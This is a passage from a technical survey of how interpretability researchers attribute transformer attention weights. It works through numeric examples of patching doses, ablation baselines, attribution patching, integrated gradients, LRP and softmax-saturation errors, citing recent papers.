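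This correction works for a feature at one key position because the weight can only move in one direction as the feature grows. The correction can fail for a feature at the query position, where the weight can rise and then fall. In the earlier example of a reversal, B's weight was 0.245, 0.333, 0.245 and 0.117 at strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Starting from a strength of 1, removing the feature and increasing it to 3 both lower the weight. The changes per unit of strength therefore have opposite signs, and each is correct for its own range.

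Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. Let m be the midpoint between a component's values on the original and matched inputs, and let Δ be the matched value minus the original one. Replacing the original value with v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

The original value corresponds to a dose of 1, the midpoint to 0, and the matched value to −1. In the example, m is 3 and Δ is 2, so removing the feature corresponds to a dose of 3. Removal therefore moves the feature further from its value in the matched text.

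Ahmad and colleagues tested common replacement values on a true-or-false task in four language models and measured the models' output. Replacing a value with a mean was neutral on average, but the dose had a magnitude above 5 for some pairs whose two values were close together. Replacing it with a value from a random input on the same task usually gave a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether that input had the same answer.

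Zero is a natural baseline for a sparse autoencoder feature that is usually inactive, but it can be arbitrary for other parts of a model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that setting a head's output to zero removes both its average and its variation, whereas replacing the output with its average removes only the variation. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the two methods' effects on accuracy correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models whose average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

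An average also depends on the texts used to compute it. Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zero gave noisy results, and they instead used averages from sentences with three unrelated names. Averages from their original sentences would have kept the information that one name appeared twice, which was part of what they wanted to remove.

### States the model never meets

A perturbed vector may lie outside the range that real text produces, and the model's response to it may not reflect its normal behaviour. Using values from real inputs reduces this risk, as does staying between the original and matched values. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the effects of individual components at three doses from −1 to 1. The lines predicted the effects at doses in between with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. The response levelled off beyond a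 full swap.

Another precaution is to test whether any other disturbance would have had the same effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, compares each intervention with another of equal size at the same place. *Attention Mean Fields* uses a similar control to measure effects on the model's output. Removing the 20 position directions raised the prediction loss by 0.0117, while removing 20 random directions raised it by 0.0011. An equivalent control for attention would compare the changes in the attention weight.

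### Features that move together

A mention of Lusaka may strengthen features for Zambia, Africa and capital cities together. Removing only one of these features at the head's input correctly shows how the head responds to that change, but the resulting combination of features may be rare in real text. Replacing the word changes all three features, so the result does not show which one matters.

Practitioners use matched texts and control texts to tell these possibilities apart. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches heads using a prompt that follows the same rule as the matched prompt but contains different tokens, so any effect that remains cannot depend on the particular tokens. A second control patches the same number of randomly chosen heads. The paper credits the circuit only if the matched prompt has a larger effect than both controls. An analyst can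 also remove each feature at a single head separately, then all of them together.

### Changes that matter only together

Disabling part of a model can fail to reveal its role if other parts can replace it. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three heads that copy "Mary", the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) explains why patching and removal can seem to give contradictory results. If several components each carry enough of a signal to change a decision, patching any one of them changes the decision, but removing any one does not.

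*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads by disabling the main heads and then measuring how much more each remaining head affects the output. On the task from Wang and colleagues, it scored 0.941 to 0.974 at ranking backup heads above others under four kinds of replacement, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.603 to 0.753 for removing heads one at a time.

The basic test of whether two features interact in their effect on attention takes four measurements: with neither feature removed, with each removed separately, and with both removed. The features interact if the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the separate effects. Testing every pair is rarely practical, since 80 active features at each of two positions make 6,400 pairs. The table of query-key attributions already gives these interactions for the attention score, so an analyst can use it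 to choose which pairs to test on the attention weight.

### When part of a change has more effect than the whole

In distributed alignment search, researchers train a direction instead of starting from a named feature. They train it so that copying only the part of a vector along that direction has the desired effect. Copying this part often changes the output more than copying the whole vector does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen.

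Let Δ now be the difference between the matched and original vectors, and let a be the gradient of the measured quantity with respect to the vector. To first order, copying the whole vector changes the quantity by a · Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

(a · d)(d · Δ).

If a set of perpendicular directions spans the whole space, these effects add up to a · Δ. One effect can therefore exceed the total only if the others add up to a negative number.

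In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, Δ is (1, 0) and a is (1, 1), so the whole patch has an effect of 1. The best direction lies halfway between Δ and a, at about (0.924, 0.383). Its effect is 1.307 × 0.924, or 1.207, and the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The learned patch moves the vector by about (0.854, 0.354). Its effect exceeds 1 because it changes the second entry, which was the same in both inputs but affects the measured quantity. Copying the perpendicular part as well would move that entry back.

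If a is (0, 1) instead, the whole patch has no effect, while the best direction has an effect of 0.5. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes an illusion of this form. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that researchers disagree about whether such effects are illusions or evidence of hidden structure in the network.

They tested their explanation by changing the training objective. At the last vector before the output, copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Directions trained with cross-entropy, an objective that rewards making the new answer more likely, had median effects 1.64 to 3.00 times as large across fourteen models. Directions trained from the same starting points to match the effect of replacing the input differed from it by a median of 3 per cent, so the excess came mainly from the objective. When they rebuilt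 the sentence pairs so that only the number of the subject changed, the excess remained in all 84 cases. At least in number-agreement tasks, then, it was not due to a second property that cancelled part of the effect of copying the whole vector.

In six smaller models, the cross-entropy directions outperformed the whole-vector patch at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with all later attention weights frozen.

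| Effect on the output, summed over locations | Share remaining with attention frozen |
|---|---|
| Whole-vector patch | 0.90 |
| Learned direction | 0.61 |
| Excess of the learned direction over the whole patch | 0.42 |

So more than half of the excess depended on changes in attention. In one film review, copying the whole vector at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced about 9% of the effect of replacing the input. Using the learned direction instead produced 86%, which fell to 9% with attention frozen. These figures measure how much of an effect on the output passes through attention weights, but not how far any particular weight moved.

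The same algebra applies when the target is an attention score. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the largest first-order change from copying along one direction is

½(a · Δ + ‖a‖‖Δ‖),

where a is now the gradient of the score. A search for the direction that moves attention most will therefore tend to combine the difference between the texts with the direction that the head reads. If the two-dimensional example described B's score, the whole patch would raise B's weight from 0.245 to 0.468, and the best single direction would raise it to 0.520. Even if the head read none of the difference between the texts, some direction would raise the score.

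A search that allows any added vector of a fixed length is even less informative. If the query and normalisation are fixed, the vector that most increases attention to a key position points along W_Kᵀq. This direction depends on the query and the head's weights, so it would be the same whatever text was at that position.

These experiments do change the attention, so such a direction can be useful for controlling a head. To explain why the head attended where it did, an analyst should also patch in the whole vector at the same position and compare the two changes in attention weight. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole patch, instead of maximising its own effect, removes most of the training pressure to exceed the patch's effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions this way for the output inside the six models, the effects closely followed those of the whole patch,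 with a slope of 0.91.

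## What do gradient-based attributions assume?

Patching measures one change per run, while a gradient can estimate the effects of many changes at once, because a single backward pass from an attention weight gives its sensitivity to every feature at every earlier position and layer. These estimates rely on an assumption about how the weight behaves between the original input and the changed one. Gradient-based methods differ in where they compute the gradient and what they multiply it by, and some also freeze parts of the model.

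### Multiplying a slope by a step

Take the feature at key position B from the previous section. It has a strength of 2, each unit adds 0.5 to B's score, and A and C keep their scores of 2 and 0. The plain gradient of B's weight with respect to the feature's strength is

w_B(1 − w_B) × 0.5 = 0.092 per unit.

This is exact for a very small change, but it doesn't measure how much of B's weight of 0.245 is due to the feature. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about gradients in general, which explain a quantity's derivative and not its value. A feature absent from the text can have a large gradient, and a strong feature can have a tiny one if the attention weight is saturated.

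Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's current strength, which gives 2 × 0.092 = 0.185. Using this product to estimate the effect of removing the feature assumes that the slope stays constant as the feature's strength falls to zero.

Attribution patching multiplies the slope by the difference between two inputs instead. If a is an internal vector on the original input, a′ is its value on the matched input and M is the target, the estimated change in M is

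∇M(a) · (a′ − a).

When a′ is zero, this equals gradient times input with the sign reversed. The feature has a strength of 4 in the matched text, so the step is 2 units in either direction.

| Target | Change to the feature | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's score | Removed | −1 | −1 |
| B's score | Raised to 4 | +1 | +1 |
| B's weight | Removed | −0.185 | −0.138 |
| B's weight | Raised to 4 | +0.185 | +0.224 |

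When the query is fixed, the gradient estimates are exact for the attention score but not for the attention weight, because they ignore the weight's curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits this kind of error into a dominant quadratic term and a cubic remainder.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that one backward pass is enough to estimate the effects of all the components. But each pass covers only one target, so explaining the attention weights on twenty key positions separately requires twenty passes.

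*AtP* (2024) identifies queries and keys as a weak point of the method because they feed directly into the softmax, where the slope may be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. Suppose a position has a weight of 0.001 and a patch would add 7 to its score. The estimated rise in weight is 0.007, but the weight actually reaches 0.523. If the target is the attention weight, an analyst can avoid this error with little extra compute by calculating the new scores and applying the softmax exactly.

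### Counting a score twice

When a position attends to itself, its vector supplies both the query and the key. Edin and colleagues show how this affects gradient times input, using single numbers in place of vectors and leaving out the division by √d. The input X is 3, the query is 4X = 12 and the key is 5X = 15, so the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to zero would lower the score by 180.

The gradient is the sum of two terms, 4 × 15 = 60 through the query and 12 × 5 = 60 through the key, which makes 120. Multiplying by 3 gives an estimate of 360, twice the true change of 180. Each term is correct on its own, since removing X from only the query or only the key would reduce the score by the whole 180, but adding the terms counts the same 180 twice.

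Edin and colleagues correct this by halving the gradient at the query-key product. The correction is exact in their example because X is the entire input on both sides and is reduced to zero. If X instead falls from 3 to 2, the score falls from 180 to 80, a drop of 100. The ordinary gradient estimates a drop of 120, and the halved gradient estimates 60. In this example, the ordinary gradient overestimates the effect of changing X to X̃ by a factor of 2X / (X + X̃), which is 2 when X is removed completely and close to 1 when the change is small.

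Halving can also misestimate the effect of removing a feature completely if the feature is only one part of the vector. Suppose a feature of strength f contributes bf + cf² to the score a position has for itself. The first term comes from pairing the feature with everything else in the vector, and the second from pairing it with itself. Gradient times input gives bf + 2cf², and half of that is bf/2 + cf². With f = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, removing the feature lowers the score by 10, but the estimate is 14 before halving and 7 after. Halving is exact only when b is zero. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that a component's output may contribute more to the query than to the key, which makes dividing by 2 too coarse.

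If the query and key are at different positions and the feature is at only one of them, gradient times input counts the feature's effect only once. It then gives the exact change in the score from removing the feature, and halving the result gives half that change.

Halving is still useful in that case for dividing up a score. In the table of sixteen query-key terms, A's score was 2.0. The row and column totals are gradient times input for the parts of the query and key vectors, respectively. Rows and columns each add up to 2.0, so together they add up to 4.0, twice the score. Halving every total corrects this, but feature F's attribution is then its share of the score, 0.5, rather than the effect of removing it, which would lower the score by 1.0.

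In Edin and colleagues' tests, halving did help GIM, their full method, rank input words better. When they removed this correction, replacing the top-ranked words changed the model's output less in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. These tests evaluated explanations of the model's output, not of its attention.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the original input with an average over a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

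IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice, the analyst computes the gradient at several points along the path and averages the results. At each point, the inputs' terms add up to M's rate of change, so the attributions add up to the total change, M(x) − M(x′). In Edin and colleagues' example, the slope is 40X. Its average between 0 and 3 is 60, and 60 × 3 gives the correct change of 180, with 90 coming through the query and 90 through the key. Between 2 and 3, the average slope is 100, and 100 × 1 gives the correct change of 100.

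With a single feature, the method returns the patching result with its sign reversed. The attribution for the feature at B is +0.138 when the baseline is zero and −0.224 when the baseline is the matched text. As with patching, the sign depends on the baseline.

With several features, the total change is fixed, but it can be divided among them in different ways. Suppose one feature supplies all of A's score of 2 and another supplies all of B's score of 5, while C scores 0. A's weight is 0.333 with both features absent and 0.047 with both present.

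| Path from the baseline | Attributed to A's feature | Attributed to B's feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features grow together | +0.279 | −0.565 | −0.286 |
| A's feature first, then B's | +0.454 | −0.740 | −0.286 |
| B's feature first, then A's | +0.040 | −0.327 | −0.286 |

The first row is the standard method. Its attributions also differ from the effects of leaving out one feature at a time, which are +0.040 for A's feature and −0.740 for B's. Those effects add up to −0.699, far from the total. Gradient times input at the original scores gives +0.090 for A's feature and −0.223 for B's.

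Integrated gradients assumes that the baseline is a sensible point of comparison and that following a straight path from it is a fair way to divide up the change in output. Arras and colleagues left the method out of their comparison partly because of the first assumption. The choice of baseline can greatly affect the quality of the explanations, zero may not be the best choice, and analysts usually have no known correct answer to guide them. The method also requires a backward pass for each point sampled on the path.

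### Passing relevance back

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the value of the target and divides it among the inputs of the last operation, then divides those amounts among the inputs of the operation before, and so on. The amounts are called relevance. At a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the output. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive rules for the other operations in an attention layer:

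- At a normalisation layer, relevance passes through unchanged, which amounts to freezing the divisor.
- At a product of two factors, each factor receives half.
- At the softmax, score i receives sᵢ(Rᵢ − wᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where Rⱼ is the relevance that has arrived at weight j.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split both from a Taylor expansion and from Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be switched on from zero. For two factors, the result matches integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

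Arras and colleagues prove that the softmax rule is gradient times input. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the total relevance is A's weight, 0.665. A's score receives 2 × 0.665 × 0.335 = 0.445, B's score receives −0.163 and C's receives nothing. These add up to 0.283, and the remaining 0.383 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by noting that the softmax gives every position an equal weight when all the scores are zero. With three positions, that weight is 0.333, so the other 0.05 in the bias term is error from the linear approximation. The product rule then gives half of A's 0.445 to the query vector and half to A's key vector.

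The shares also depend on where zero lies on the scale of scores. Adding 1 to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, but A's share rises from 0.445 to 0.668, B's falls from −0.163 to −0.326, and C's falls from 0 to −0.060. Computing relevance for individual scores therefore assumes that a score of zero is meaningful, although zero has no special meaning in the softmax.

Arras and colleagues show that software can run LRP as gradient times input with a few changes to the backward pass. For a product, it lets the gradient pass through half the value and treats the other half as a constant, so the output stays the same and the gradient halves. Their version ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing toolbox. The equivalence also makes LRP's assumptions easier to see, because it shows that LRP is gradient times input with halved gradients through products and several quantities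 treated as constants.

### The same product, grouped differently

Implementation invariance requires that two programs that compute the same function give the same explanation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equal-split rule violates this requirement, using the product of 2, 3 and 4 as an example.

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
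|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

If 2 and 3 are multiplied first, 12 goes to 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, which splits into 6 for each. If 3 and 4 are multiplied first, 12 goes to 2, and 3 and 4 get 6 each. In both cases, setting any one of the numbers to zero removes the full 24. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 8 to each number in either order.

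An attention score avoids this problem if the normalisation is frozen, because only two of its factors depend on the input, the vectors at the query and key positions. A head's output has a third, the value vectors. You et al. tested the effect of multiplication order in two small image classifiers with one attention layer and no softmax. The networks shared their weights and computed the same function, but one multiplied queries by keys first and the other multiplied keys by values first. The LRP attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while those from integrated gradients and leave-one-out each had a correlation of 1. The experiment has no direct equivalent in a standard transformer, because the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping.

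Consistency did not guarantee that attributions matched the effects of leaving inputs out. In the same networks, the correlation with these leave-one-out effects was −0.37 for integrated gradients and close to zero for LRP.

### When ignoring attention gives a better match

An older version of LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the value vectors. You et al. compared it with the version by Achtibat et al. on a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. They masked each token, measured the change in the model's output, and correlated these changes with the attributions.

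| Method | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDB, with longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance through values only | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Relevance through values and attention | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Ignoring attention gives a large advantage on SST and a negligible one on IMDB. On SST, the advantage came mostly from the later layers. Using the values-only rule only in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, while using it only in layers 1 to 6 gave 0.29. This pattern did not hold on IMDB, where the correlations were 0.26 for the later layers and 0.29 for the earlier ones.

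You et al. blame the softmax rule. It uses the slope at the original scores, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a token, and it can assign relevance to default attention that no particular token caused. If they are right, omitting the path through attention harms the attributions less than estimating it badly.

Including attention does better in other tests. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order of relevance, first starting with the most relevant and then with the least, and measured the area between the two curves. For Llama 2 7B predicting Wikipedia text, their version scored 10.93 and the values-only version 7.85. Arras and colleagues checked how highly each method ranked the subject of a sentence when explaining the model's choice of a singular or plural verb, with a score of 1 meaning that the subject always came first. On GPT-2 small, the values-only version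 scored 0.71 and the full version 0.63, but on Llama 3.2 1B the values-only version scored 0.53 and the full version 0.81. They could not explain why the methods' ranking changed with the model.

All of these tests evaluate explanations of the output. The values-only version cannot explain an attention weight, because it assigns no attribution to the query and key vectors that produced the weight.

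In *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared the gradient that reaches the input tokens through attention weights and normalisation divisors with the gradient that reaches them by other routes. In a sentiment classifier on the SST-2 dataset, the first had an average size of 0.0006 and the second 10.35. In a translation model, the figures were 2.26 and 15.05. Blocking the gradient through the weights and divisors improved integrated gradients on both sentiment datasets but made it slightly worse on translation. Saturation and attention self-repair also make this gradient small, so a small value does not prove that attention hardly matters.

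### Linear forms that reproduce the output

Treating attention as given also allows an exact linear description of a transformer on one input. In Edin and colleagues' example, holding the query at 12 makes the score 12 × 5 × X, or 60X, which is exactly 180 at X = 3. But a slight rise in X also raises the query, so the score actually changes at a rate of 120, not 60.

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, write a whole transformer in this way. They keep the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values the model computed on an input X. They also replace each activation function in the feed-forward blocks with the ratio of its output to its input. What remains is a linear operator T_X with

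F(X) = T_X X,

where F is the model and additive constants are left out. The operator has a coefficient for the contribution of every entry of every input vector to every entry of every output vector. Multiplying these coefficients by the original input reproduces the model's output.

The replacement for activation functions also makes the coefficients differ from sensitivities. For GELU, a common smooth activation function, an input of 1 gives an output of 0.841, so the ratio of output to input is 0.841, while the slope is 1.083. For ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the ratio and the slope are the same. This is why Yang and colleagues could prove that a transformer with ReLU is linear on a given input once attention and normalisation are held constant, with coefficients equal to the gradient under the same restrictions.

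In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the linear form of the head multiplies A's value vector by a fixed weight of 0.665 and has no term for the query and keys that produced that weight. It can therefore show how much of the information at A reached the output, but not why A received 0.665 of the attention. On a different text, the model would compute new attention weights, so the linear form would have to be rebuilt.

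Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error of applying T_X to a nearby input X + ε:

error ≤ ‖T_X‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖.

The bound doesn't establish that the operator predicts changes well, because its second term alone is the error of predicting that the output doesn't change.

Their experiments give better evidence. They averaged the operators from three examples of a relation, such as the one between "teacher" and "school", and applied the average to new subjects in the language model Pythia-1B. For most relations, the averaged operator matched the model's answer more often than an earlier method based on derivatives did. In tests that masked the most important tokens, the operator did clearly better on BERT than other ways of combining attention weights, but the results were less clear for models that generate text. Both experiments concern the model's representations or output,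 with attention taken as given.

### Following the gradient back to the tokens

So far the changed feature has been at the head's own input. To explain attention in terms of words, an analyst has to backpropagate the gradient through the earlier layers, including attention heads whose weights also depend on the words.

Suppose an earlier head wrote the feature at B. It gave half its attention to a word with a property of strength 4 and half to a position that contributed nothing, so the feature's strength at B is 0.5 × 4 = 2, as before. Suppose also that each unit of the property adds 0.2 to the word's score in the earlier head. One more unit then strengthens the feature at B in two ways:

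- Copying half of the extra unit adds 0.5.
- The extra attention to the word adds 0.25 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, where 0.25 is the slope of the earlier attention weight.

The feature at B therefore grows by 0.7 per unit, and B's weight in the later head grows by 0.7 × 0.092 ≈ 0.065, which is the correct sensitivity. Freezing the earlier attention would give 0.046 instead.

For removing the word, however, the gradient with earlier attention frozen gives the better estimate. Multiplying each slope by the strength of 4 gives 0.185 with earlier attention frozen and 0.259 with the full gradient, while removing the word lowers B's weight by 0.138. The full gradient counts the word twice, once for what the earlier head copied and once for the attention that let it copy anything. This is one way that freezing earlier attention can bring an attribution closer to leave-one-out, even though that attention depends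 on the word.

The same word can also reach both the query position and the key position of the later head, which brings back the double counting of the score. The amount of double counting depends on how strongly the word contributes to each side, so a fixed correction of one half is no longer reliable. Edin and colleagues note that the many possible routes also make it hard to determine which attention scores in later layers a change to an early vector will affect.

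Gradient times input is also awkward to interpret at the level of words. It estimates the effect of shrinking a word's embedding to zero, but a vector of zeros does not normally correspond to any word. Edin and colleagues instead used the embedding of a whitespace token as the comparison. This is a real token, but the attributions then depend on which token is chosen.

Gradients carried through many layers can be too noisy to rank words. In Achtibat and colleagues' test with Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, gradient times input scored 0.18, while their version of LRP scored 10.93. In Arras and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small, gradient times input ranked the subject of the sentence no higher than random attributions did. Both tests evaluated explanations of the model's output. A gradient from an attention weight in a late layer passes through many of the same operations back to the tokens, but one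 that stops at the head's own input passes through only the softmax, the query-key product and one normalisation.

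## When is the linear approximation accurate enough?

When a feature changes at one key position and the query and normalisation stay fixed, the only nonlinear step between the feature and the attention weight is the softmax. The error of a linear estimate then depends only on the position's starting weight and the change in its score. The estimate is accurate for small changes in score, but it can miss nearly the whole effect when a weight that starts near 0 or 1 changes a lot.

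### How the error grows

Let w be the starting weight and c the change in score. Expanding the logistic curve around its starting point gives

change in weight = w(1 − w)c × [1 + (1 − 2w)c/2 + …].

The part before the brackets is the linear estimate. To leading order, it is off by (1 − 2w)c/2 as a fraction of its own value. Key position B has a weight of 0.245, so if its score rises by 1, the fraction is 0.255. Increasing the linear estimate of 0.185 by that fraction gives 0.232, close to the actual rise of 0.224. If the score falls by 1, the fraction is −0.255, and the estimated fall shrinks from 0.185 to 0.138, which matches the actual fall.

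The actual change stays within about 10 per cent of the linear estimate if the score moves by no more than roughly 0.2 when the weight starts near zero or one, or 0.4 when it starts at B's weight. At a starting weight of one half, the leading error term is zero, so the score can move by about 1.2.

The formula also shows whether a linear estimate overstates or understates the change. Below a weight of one half, the curve bends upwards, so the estimate overstates a fall and understates a rise, unless the rise is very large. Above one half, the reverse is true.

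### Saturated weights

If a position has an attention weight of 0.01 and a feature raises its score by 5, the linear estimate of the rise in weight is about 0.05, because the slope is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The weight actually rises by 0.59, to 0.60.

Now suppose a position has a weight of 0.99 and removing a feature lowers its score by 6. The slope is again 0.0099, so the estimated fall in weight is 0.06. The weight actually drops to 0.20, a fall of 0.79. An analyst who relied on the slope would conclude that the feature hardly matters, even though the position would lose most of its attention without it.

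Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that a small weight w becomes large once its score has risen by about L, the natural logarithm of 1/w. L is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01 and 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. If the weight starts at 0.01, a rise of 2.6 (2 less than L) leaves it at no more than about 0.12, and a rise of 6.6 (2 more than L) takes it to at least 0.88. By symmetry, a weight of 0.99 stays above one half until its score has fallen by about 4.6.

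Tanyel and Ayvaz make the approximation much more accurate by computing the gradient halfway between the original and the matched vector, which cancels the quadratic part of the error. In the two saturated cases, this predicts a rise of 0.49 and a fall of 0.84, whereas the gradient at the original vector predicts 0.05 and 0.06. The method still fails if the step is long enough. For a score that rises by 10 from a weight of 0.01, it predicts a rise of 2.4, which is impossible because a weight cannot exceed 1.

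They tested this idea on the model's output, using the last vector before it and sets in which every pair of inputs also appears in reverse. For these sets, the theory predicts that the halfway gradient's average error is half as large as the starting-point gradient's and has the opposite sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of the 882 cases where neither error was zero, and the median ratio of the halfway error to the starting-point error was −0.52.

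### Early evidence of missed effects

Attribution patching, which multiplies a gradient by the difference between two inputs, showed large errors soon after researchers began to use it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to rank the connections between a model's components by their effect on the output. On a task of completing Python docstrings, they found that its estimates correlated weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27).

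The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they infer from this that the method overestimates effects by a factor of about two. A weak correlation flattens a fitted line by itself, so the slope is poor evidence for a constant factor. The evidence of overestimation is better for the outlying connections. When they gradually moved the value on one of these from the original input to the matched one, the output's response flattened along the way, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimates the total change.

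The method's rankings were more useful than the sizes it estimated. On two of three tasks, it recovered previously identified circuits better than a slower algorithm that runs every patch.

Syed and colleagues also point out that the method fails when the gradient is exactly zero. This happens if the target is a distance from the model's original output, because that distance is at its minimum before anything changes. Measuring how far a head's whole attention pattern has moved would cause the same problem, which an analyst can avoid by using a single weight or score as the target.

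### Recomputing the softmax exactly

In *AtP*, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced many missed effects to saturation. They ranked the queries, keys, values and outputs of the attention heads in Pythia-12B by their true effect on the model's output, then by attribution patching's estimates. Many components with large effects had low estimates, especially queries and keys. Patching these queries and keys often changed the attention weights considerably, as expected if the softmax was saturated on the original input.

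Their repair calculates the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for what follows it. For queries, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the matched input and store the query vectors. Run it on the original input and store the key vectors and attention weights.
2. Combine each query from the matched input with the keys from the original input, and apply the softmax. This gives the attention weights that the patch would produce.
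3. Subtract the original weights.
4. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

Patching one key changes the attention of every later query position, so recomputing every attention pattern for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the text's length. But a new key changes only one score for each query, so the new weights can be computed directly from the shift in that position's log-odds, in time that grows only with the square of the length. In the first saturated case, the log-odds go from −4.6 to 0.4, so the weight goes from 0.01 to 0.60 and every other weight is multiplied by 0.40. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

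Only the fourth step is an approximation, and an analyst who is explaining the attention weight can stop after the second.

Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation between routes also causes missed effects. Suppose a component raises the target by 0.50 along one route and lowers it by 0.48 along another. The net effect is 0.02. If the gradient overestimates the second route by 10 per cent, the estimate becomes −0.028, which has the wrong sign. To address this, they compute the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and average the absolute values. This finds components that the ordinary estimate misses, but taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect.

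The paper evaluated how quickly each method found the components with the largest effects, assuming that the analyst then checks the top candidates by patching them. It did not test whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate. It recommends the softmax repair for queries and keys. For neurons, and other places that don't feed directly into a nonlinearity, it recommends plain attribution patching when averaging over many inputs.

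### Estimating the error itself

*When Attribution Patching Lies*, by Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang, gives a general way to estimate the error without running the patch. Let a be an internal vector, δ the change that the patch makes to it, and M the target. The actual effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the linear estimate is ∇M · δ. The difference between them is

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M at a. The first term measures how much the slope changes along the direction of the patch. The remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ limits how fast H itself changes along the way. It therefore shrinks faster than the first term as the patch gets smaller.

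The formula needs only the product Hδ, which avoids computing H in full, a step that would take far too much computation. A first backward pass gives the gradient. The analyst takes its dot product with δ and differentiates the result in a second backward pass, which gives Hδ. On Pythia-410M, the calculation took 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

Zhang and Wang use the quadratic term in two ways. Dividing its size by the size of the linear estimate gives a reliability score:

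R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|).

The linear estimate is probably good if the score is far below 1, but the error may be as large as the estimate if the score is near 1. Adding the quadratic term to the linear estimate gives a corrected estimate.

For a feature at one key position, with the attention weight as the target, R is |1 − 2w| × |c| / 2, the absolute value of the fraction in the earlier expansion. If a feature contributes to an attention score through both the query and the key, and the normalisation is frozen, the quadratic correction is exact because the score has no higher-order terms. In Edin and colleagues' example of double counting, the linear estimate of the fall was 360, and the quadratic term reduces it by 180 to the true fall of 180.

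If the patch is large, one correction isn't enough. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts, computes a new gradient and a new quadratic term at the start of each part, and adds up the results. This reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K² but takes K times as much computation.

The table applies both versions to attention weights. The last row uses the earlier example of a reversal, in which each unit of a feature at the query position raises the scores of A, B and C by 0, 1 and 2.

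| Change | Reliability score | Linear estimate | One correction | Five steps | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.245, score raised by 1 | 0.26 | +0.185 | +0.232 | +0.224 | +0.224 |
| Weight of 0.01, score raised by 5 | 2.45 | +0.05 | +0.17 | +0.59 | +0.59 |
| Weight of 0.99, score lowered by 6 | 2.94 | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.82 | −0.79 |
| B's weight, three units of the query feature | 0.24 | +0.42 | +0.32 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

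The reliability score correctly flags both saturated cases but misses the reversal. Along a feature at the query position, the second derivative of the weight on j is wⱼ[(gⱼ − ḡ)² − V], where V is the attention-weighted variance of the score gains. At the starting point of the example, (gⱼ − ḡ)² is 0.331 and V is 0.424. These nearly cancel, so the quadratic term is small even though the weight soon reverses direction. The linear estimate has the wrong sign, yet its reliability score is below 0.3, Zhang and Wang's threshold for trusting it. The score describes the curve only near the starting point, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the estimate has the right sign for a large change.

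### Measured errors in models up to nine billion parameters

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on five model families. They patched the outputs of attention heads and measured the log-probability of the correct next word. Their main measure is the average error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects.

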